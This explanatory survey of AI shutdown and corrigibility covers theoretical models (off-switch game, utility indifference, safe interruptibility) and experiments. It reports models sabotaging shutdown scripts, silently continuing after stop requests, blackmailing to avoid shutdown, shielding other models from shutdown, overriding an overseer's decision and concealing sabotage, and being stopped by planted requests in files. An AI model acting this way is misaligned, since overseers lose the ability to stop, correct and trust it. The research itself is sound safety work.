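If the bookkeeper rejects a genuine invoice with probability e and approves a forged one with the same probability, asking her is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. This is better than paying at once only if e is below 0.4.

That threshold equals the agent's own chance of being wrong, as it does whenever the stakes are equal and the agent thinks the invoice is more likely genuine than forged. An agent that is 99 per cent sure will bypass a bookkeeper who errs more than once in a hundred decisions. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

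They also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. For this case, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact limit. If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is, the agent defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With β = 5, the person allows an action worth +10 about 88 per cent of the time. If σ, the agent's uncertainty, is 10, the agent defers when it expects the action to be worth between −10 and +10. If σ falls to 5, the range shrinks to between −2.5 and +2.5. The range is proportional to σ², so halving σ cuts it by three quarters.

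Deference is even more fragile when the stakes are unequal. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that may book a hotel for its user. The assistant believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and +90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she answers correctly. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant should book without asking, because it has much more to lose from a wrong refusal than from a wrong approval.

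The assistant can also hear her answer and then decide for itself. At an error rate of 2 per cent, this option is worth 40, slightly more than obeying her, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she answered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model, in which the person is the only source of information. An agent with other sources could disable its switch, look up the answer and then decide.

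Neth's most serious objection concerns the agent's initial beliefs. In the forged-email case, the email might make the agent 99 per cent sure that the new bank account is genuine. The agent would then calculate that it should skip the bookkeeper, just when she could do the most good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct. But Neth replies that specifying the right initial beliefs about human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the right goals, which is the difficulty the game was supposed to avoid.

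Defenders can answer that an agent should overrule an unreliable person. Neth accepts this when the agent's beliefs are reasonable, but a person outside the system often cannot tell whether they are. This is a good reason to put the approval gate in the harness, where the agent's confidence does not affect it.

Designers still shouldn't build agents that ignore uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper does not prove that uncertainty is sufficient.

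### When the agent knows something the person does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), drop this assumption and find that an agent may not always defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

In their example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

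| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. If the agent instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the four cases are worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 1.75. So the agent has a reason to bypass the user some of the time, even though it shares her goals completely.

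If the agent could tell her everything it knows, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that deference can always be optimal once the agent can pass on its whole observation. Partial improvements are less predictable. In some of their games, giving the person better information or allowing a limited exchange of messages leads the agent to defer less often, because a new joint strategy becomes worthwhile. An approval request should therefore include the evidence behind it, since a bookkeeper who sees only a sum and a supplier's name cannot tell when to refuse.

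Agrawal and colleagues show that agents which would each defer when alone may not defer as a group. Individual deference is enough if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but not in several common cases where the values don't add up this way. For example, if two agents hold the same invoice, paying it twice is not worth twice as much as paying it once.

### Making shutdown worth as much as carrying on

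Soares and colleagues start from an agent that already has a goal, possibly a flawed one, and ask how to add a shutdown button. The agent's combined utility function should meet five conditions:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause the press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build further agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
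5. Otherwise, it lets the agent pursue its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not reliably stop an agent from trying to influence whether it is shut down. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from normal work. If shutting down earns 20, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it earns 500, the agent has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the number of points the agent expects from normal work changes.

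Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapted from Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the reward for each action the agent considers. It adds a correction to the shutdown reward:

correction = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if somebody presses

If normal work is worth 100 and shutdown 20, the correction is 80. If the expected value of normal work rises to 1,000, the correction rises to 980. The correction always makes the two cases worth the same, so the agent will not give up any reward to change the chance that someone presses the button. After a press, the agent shuts down because its next action can still affect the shutdown reward but not the correction.

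But an agent that is indifferent to the stop button also has no reason to keep it working. Suppose the agent is writing control software for building machinery. A version that obeys the button is worth 99 points in normal work and 20 in a shutdown. A version that ignores it is worth 100 in normal work and −1,000 in a shutdown, because the machines keep moving. The correction adds 1,100 points to the second version's shutdown value, bringing it back up to 100. The agent therefore chooses the version that ignores the button, because it scores one point higher.

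The agent also has a perverse incentive to "manage the news". Suppose it will receive 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a device that presses its own shutdown button on tails, then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected normal utility without a press is therefore 10, and the correction gives the agent the same amount after a press. The agent values the device at 10, so it builds it.

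Soares and colleagues think that calculating the effects of actions differently might remove the coin problem. They think the agent's neglect of the switch is harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it. In practice, people can maintain a switch that the agent merely ignores, and a key set to expire will still do so. This protection weakens once the agent writes software or starts subagents that nobody has checked.

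Two proposals from 2025 address the neglect directly. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert any goal into one that meets all the conditions except the fourth, with an extension for newly built agents. Unlike the off-switch game, this method does not require an agent that already serves human interests, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses several separate utilities in a strict order of priority, so that no amount of ordinary success can make up for a loss of control. Its definitions include a check that an "off" command really leaves the agent off.

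Soares and colleagues foresaw a problem with strict priority. An agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else could use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it would still shut down. A designer has to decide how much effort is enough, and neither the fourth nor the fifth condition specifies an amount.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

The agents in these models start with fixed goals, but many real agents learn their behaviour by trial and error from rewards, which is called reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way could learn to avoid interruptions even if its designer never gave it a reason to.

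Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and whenever it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. A trip outside then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner only meant the shutdowns to keep it dry.

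Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not change what it finally learns. It should come to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does so can depend on a single term in the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

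- **Q-learning:** reward + γ × the value of the best next action
- **Sarsa:** reward + γ × the value of the next action actually taken

The factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ = 0.9 and that, once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced shutdown is worth 0. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 0.9 because it uses the best action's value, even when a person forced a different action. Sarsa averages over the actions that occurred, half of which were shutdowns, and gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in to sort.

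Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When someone interrupts the robot, the modified Sarsa updates its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen itself, instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that could learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer can simulate. This agent is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable agent must resist interruption.

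The proofs describe long-run behaviour when the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. This exploration requires the stop command to fail sometimes at first. Its reliability rises to 100 per cent only over time, which would be a serious drawback in a real emergency stop. The theory also does not show whether designers can easily give the property to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of learning a value for each action. These methods include the usual ways of training language models with rewards.

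An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it also doesn't prepare for interruptions. It would not save its work before a planned shutdown, and Orseau and Armstrong say that this case may need a completely different solution. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when there are several agents, each can also learn from interruptions of the others.

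### No preference between a long run and a short one

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one.

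Thornley's solution is to remove the preference. His agent compares two futures only if they are equally long. It prefers earning three coins in two steps to earning one coin in two steps, but has no preference between a two-step future and a five-step future, whatever each contains. This differs from indifference. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays one euro more, but an extra euro won't decide the choice for someone who cannot rank nursing against teaching. In the same way, extra coins in the long future do not make Thornley's agent prefer it. Resisting shutdown usually takes resources, and the agent has no reason to give them up for a longer run.

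Thorstad describes a 2026 test by Cullen and colleagues, who trained small agents to behave in this way. The agents collected coins on a grid and could step on a button that made the game longer. Their reward fell if they kept choosing the same length. Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent chooses every available length equally often. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects within its chosen length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

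Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a loss. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game ten. A neutral agent that picks each game half the time and collects every available coin gets a perfect score but averages 5.5 coins. An ordinary agent would extend the game and take ten. If the long game offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would average about 500. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

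The loss arises only where the agent can affect how long it runs. If the company sets the invoice agent's working hours, neutrality causes almost no loss. The loss would matter if the agent had to renew its own server rental to finish the month's accounts. Thornley wants to remove an agent's incentive to keep itself running, so designers who want an agent to do so for good purposes have to give up some of the protection.

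Thorstad also questions whether the theorem describes the situation people worry about, since nobody in it asks the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes would count disobedience as a drawback. This reply relies on the central assumption of the off-switch game, that the agent cares what people want and learns from what they say, so it is open to Neth's objections.

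Some recent work combines the approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an agent assists a person whose preferences it has to learn. It attaches a shutdown instruction to every action and requires preferences about the work and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other. *The Oversight Game* (2025) does not rely on uncertainty about preferences, and examines when people should use their limited capacity for oversight.

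### From a theorem to a trained model

A theorem can establish that a system which calculates in a certain way has, or lacks, a reason to resist shutdown. According to Neth, strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, give interesting guarantees that may not apply to any real system, while weak assumptions apply to many systems but guarantee little. He adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the proofs.

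Negative results depend less than positive ones on how simple the model is. If utility indifference fails in a world with three time steps and one button, the method alone guarantees nothing in a more complicated world. Success in the small world shows only that the method is worth trying elsewhere.

In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar tried to connect the mathematics to training. As Thorstad explains, they assume that training fixes how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, and that every set of rewards consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or go to a state that it can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, swapping the rewards of those two outcomes turns any set of rewards that favours shutdown into an equally likely set that favours carrying on. The agent therefore has at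 most an even chance of choosing shutdown, and that chance falls as the number of states it can keep returning to grows.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Trained models carry over what they have learned, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because albino snakes were absent from its training. An agent that has obeyed stop commands in a hundred kinds of task will probably obey in the next, though no theorem guarantees it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier results by Turner and colleagues, arguing that one can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible rearrangements of an agent's values would lead to.

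Researchers disagree about whether training tends to make AI systems accept or resist being switched off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real agents usually treat their goals as settled, in which case the off-switch game offers little protection. It also presents the opposing view of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, that rewarding deference and penalising the avoidance of shutdown could make corrigibility stable. Mathematical models can show what follows from either view, but finding out which one describes trained models requires experiments on them.

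## Experiments on whether AI models accept being stopped

In the simplest experiment of this kind, researchers give a language model a task and tell it partway through that its machine is about to shut down. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran this experiment in May 2025 with basic maths problems. Each model worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and ran a command to get the next problem. After the third problem, a warning appeared that the machine would shut down when the model asked for another. Palisade had already instructed the models to allow the shutdown.

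According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, Palisade Research tested whether AI models would obey an instruction to allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time. Palisade saw more interference when it left the instruction out.

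Palisade later extended the test to thirteen models, counting a run as resistance only if the model succeeded in continuing to answer questions. Thorstad reports that without an instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the instruction explicitly covered unfinished tasks, but in only 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over all others.

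Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under the strictest wording. Where the instruction was placed may explain the difference. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication project, notes that Palisade saw more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes, than in the user's message. With the instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs, compared with one run in 100 in May. This is awkward for companies, which would normally put a shutdown rule in the system prompt.

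### Conflicting instructions or self-preservation

Palisade's models had two instructions that they could not both follow: finish the problems, and allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a team of researchers tested whether this conflict was enough to explain the results. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

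| Instructions to the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

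The team reasoned that a model with a drive to survive would resist most when it faced replacement, and would also resist after finishing its work. Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions of the experiment. In the runs where Gemini ignored the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned the need to complete the task or save its progress.

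The 7 per cent in the first row overstates how often the model resisted shutdown. The team counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including trying to hand in the answers early. Sometimes the model did nothing, apparently because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions both corrected this misunderstanding and established which instruction took priority, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

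A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model fails in none of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit, roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). The replication that BlueDot published used only 100 runs per version, all on o4-mini. It found resistance in about 15 per cent of runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with DeepMind's, so the true rate with DeepMind's instructions could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

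Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own set-up and found it less effective than DeepMind's wording. Live Science reports that Palisade's researchers considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as explanations, but said that these "can't be the whole explanation". Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt.

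Both groups connect the behaviour to the unfinished task, but they differ on what it implies. DeepMind's team sees a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, but no strong evidence that a model was pursuing its own agenda. A reader commenting on the team's post objected that a model which works out that staying on will help it finish is reasoning exactly as the theory of shutdown avoidance predicts. The reader argued that the explicit instruction merely outweighed this reasoning, and that nobody can write such an instruction for every harmful step a model might find useful. A member of the team replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is much narrower than a general tendency to stay running, and that the experiment gives no evidence of a general tendency.

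Thorstad adds that the test involved one kind of task, in which carrying on harmed nobody. An agent that has learned to weigh harm to people might behave differently if continuing were dangerous, and Palisade's test cannot show whether it would. Still, anyone who deploys an agent should state that a stop command outranks the task, because adding that sentence is easy and it prevented nearly all the resistance in most of the models.

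### Stop requests to the models of 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) tested seven newer models on a much wider range of work. They took recordings of agents doing software tasks, cut them at random points, inserted a request to stop and noted how the model responded. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. With 50 recordings from each source, six versions of the request and ten cutting points, they ran 63,000 tests across the seven models.

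The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask the harness to check the request's digital signature. It failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. These rates matter when a company has to stop many agents at once. If each of 100 agents independently fails to stop with a probability of 1.4 per cent, the chance that at least one carries on is about 76 per cent (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰). At 0.3 per cent, the highest rate for the two most compliant models, the chance is about 26 per cent.

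Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without the signature check, so that the model had no means of telling whether a request was genuine. In a third version, they hid a stop request in a file or other data that the agent read during its work. An agent should ignore such a request, because anyone who can edit the file could have written it. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped on a planted request |
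|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check on who sent a request, a model that obeys nearly every genuine request tends to obey forged ones as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored its operator, but a forged request in a file stopped it 26 times out of 32. Anthropic's Fable 5 almost never obeyed planted requests, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones without the check and none with it. Much of what looks like resistance is therefore uncertainty about who is asking, and a company can remove much of that uncertainty by signing its stop commands.

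Models sometimes fail to stop even after asking for a check of the request's signature and learning that the request is genuine. Such cases made up 61 per cent of the failures to stop on SWE-chat. In about a quarter of all SWE-chat failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Some failures were milder. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

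Without the signature check, 77 per cent of failures were also silent, meaning that the model continued its task without refusing or asking for more time. An operator who watches for refusals would miss these failures, so the harness should check that work has stopped.

Grok 4 had the worst results in Palisade's study, while in Biyani and colleagues' study Grok 4.6 ignored at most 0.4 per cent of the requests it could verify. The two tests differ too much to credit this to better training. Palisade measured whether a model interfered with a shutdown mechanism, whereas Biyani and colleagues measured whether it agreed to stop when asked. They blocked any further work on the benchmark tasks, so a model had nothing to tamper with. They also did not test whether a model would try to keep its operator from sending the request, so an agent that talked its operator out of a shutdown would count as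 fully compliant.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closer to Palisade's question. They gave ten models seven realistic office and computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In three of the jobs, the shortcut meant getting around maintenance, cost or shutdown controls. In one of these three, the agent had to save another model's training before a cost limit ended it, and the official procedure allowed it to export the results or request an extension.

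Across all the jobs, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut led to success, raised the rate most, by 15.7 percentage points. This suggests that an agent facing a shutdown should have a permitted way to save its work or ask for more time. The researchers designed the jobs to avoid the conflicting instructions in Palisade's test, and rule-breaking became rare but still occurred.

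Another 2026 study, from the University of California, examined whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a model it had a history of friendly exchanges with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the instructions did not stress completing a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that self-preserving sabotage almost vanished when they removed such emphasis, so pressure to finish is a less convincing explanation here. According to a later Fortune article (2026), the California team proposed two other explanations. The models may reproduce patterns of loyalty from human writing, or they may have a general aversion to actions that seem to harm other agents. The study does not establish which is right.

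### Rewarding indifference to the length of a run

If models resist being stopped because they are inclined to finish their tasks, developers could try to change the training. One option is the reward that made small agents on a grid neutral about how long a run lasted. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) also used this reward to train two language models, Qwen and Llama. They then tested the models in a situation unlike the training, where a model could accept a loss to influence when it would shut down.

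An agent with no preference about how long it runs should never give anything up to influence its shutdown. Training lowered Qwen's average probability of doing so from 62 to 30 per cent, and Llama's from 42 to 23 per cent. The share of cases in which influencing the shutdown was the model's most likely choice fell from more than half to about 1 per cent for Qwen and to zero for Llama.

The difference between the two measures matters because language models usually pick their output at random according to its probability, so an option with a 30 per cent probability comes up in about three runs out of ten even if it is never the most likely one. The training moved both models in the intended direction, and the effect carried over to a new situation, but neither model could be relied on to let itself be switched off.

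### Written principles and the reasons behind them

Developers also write down how a model should behave when people correct it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites three of the constitution's clauses that bear on oversight: Claude should not secretly sabotage or withhold effort on its assigned tasks, should not deceive or manipulate the people and companies it answers to, and should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. Google had published none for Gemini when Lynch and colleagues wrote their paper.

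Under these clauses, a model may openly object to a shutdown or a correction, but it may not secretly work against it. The clauses only matter in practice if training turns them into behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic.

Kutasov and colleagues started from the finding that Claude 4 models in simulated offices sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid a shutdown. They trace this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations in which the model had no tools. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model apparently reverted to behaviour learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about rebellious machines. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

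Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well reduced its average rate of misconduct on three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

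The researchers then got the same result with one twenty-eighth of the text, using conversations in which the AI faces no dilemma itself but gives a considered reply to a user who asks for advice on a difficult ethical question. Claude drafted the replies and then rewrote them to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19 per cent, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have accounted for most of the effect.

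In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later training with rewards, which matters because a model might learn to put the task first during that stage. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if the rewards encouraged it.

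Another drawback of training directly on the test scenarios was that it lowered the test scores without improving the results of separate audits, so it hid the problem more than it solved it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, scored near zero on blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Opus 4.5's success on the original tests, where it scored zero, did not fully extend to a simulation by Lynch and colleagues. In the simulation, the model works as a research agent in an AI laboratory and has objected to an experiment, but the project's leader has considered the objection and overruled it. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Opus 4.6 intervened in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and concealed it in 11.

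These counts overstate how often an average user would see these failures, because the researchers were searching for them and adjusted the scenario partly using Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they show that a model can stop blackmailing people and still not accept a decision that has gone against it. The Claude models followed the clauses on secrecy in this scenario, but in some runs most of them were unwilling to leave the final decision to a person.

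Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over to new situations much better than others. They measured this mainly on two older models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, in simulated dilemmas that Anthropic devised. A company that deploys a newer agent for different work cannot assume that the improvement extends to its agent.

### Why a test rate is not a rate in use

The frequency with which an agent ignores stop requests at work depends on the situations it meets:

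rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of the situation in use × failure rate in that situation)

Experiments measure how often models fail to stop in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises in practice. On SWE-chat, models failed to stop in 2.7 per cent of cases when a person just told them to stop, and in 0.3 per cent when the message said that the team had cancelled the task. The same agents could therefore look nine times worse in one company than in another because people there phrase their requests differently. The tests are better for comparing conditions, and they reliably show that a clear order of priority lowers resistance and that a blocked official procedure raises rule-breaking.

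The formula also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as at work, which researchers cannot easily check. In the DeepMind experiment, in 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Some of the recorded failures may therefore have been attempts to solve the puzzle. A test can also overstate compliance, if a model complies because it thinks it is in a safety test.

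Lynch and colleagues checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved differently when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, which happened in 12 of 20 runs. The model covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The rates are close, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a difference, and a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Transcripts look less like tests when they are based on realistic material. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. For the benchmark tasks, the average estimate was above 90 per cent even before the stop request. For the developers' sessions, it was 43 per cent before the request and 79 per cent after it, about the same as the 81 per cent for transcripts of genuine use. Because the method works on any recording, a company could insert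 stop requests into its own agent's past sessions, and the invoice agent's sessions would probably be more informative than any benchmark. But the rise from 43 to 79 per cent suggests that the stop request is itself one of the strongest signs of a test. This may remain true as long as models receive such requests more often in experiments than at work.

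## Studies of people who supervise AI

An AI agent that always stops when told to still needs a person to notice the problem and give the order. Many rules on AI assume that people who can override a system will do so when necessary. Experiments with radiologists, bankers, recruiters and software testers suggest that people often let errors through, even when they are experienced or have been warned about the system.

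### Following wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by deciding in advance when the AI will be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

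| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The experiment also does not show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images without that advice.

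A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham compared how well people read mammograms with and without a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and again with the tool six weeks later. In cases where the tool had missed a cancer, readers caught a median of 71 per cent of cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it.

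The tool's false alarms did no such damage. Of the healthy cases it wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the tool and 21 per cent without it. So a fraud check may put the bookkeeper at more risk by missing a forged email than by flagging a genuine invoice. The figures may differ in a clinic, because two thirds of the test cases had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

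### Losing track of what is happening

People who rely on a system can also lose situational awareness, their sense of what is happening and what is about to happen. Chen's team used eye-tracking cameras to look for signs of this. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI, and each look lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are tiny compared with the drop in cancers found. The readers seem to have kept looking but judged what they saw differently.

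The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) summarises a 1999 flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues, in which an automated aid failed to flag some events. People with the aid missed 41 per cent of those events, while people working without any aid missed 3 per cent. Missed events are only an indirect sign of lost awareness, since a person may know the state of the aircraft and still wait for the alert.

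### Overseeing a biased adviser

Overseers may also see that a recommendation is questionable but not want to change it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission in 2023, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then used the results to train models to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models' inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

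The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The human overseers did not prevent this discrimination. The fair models reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, because people also overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians both tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

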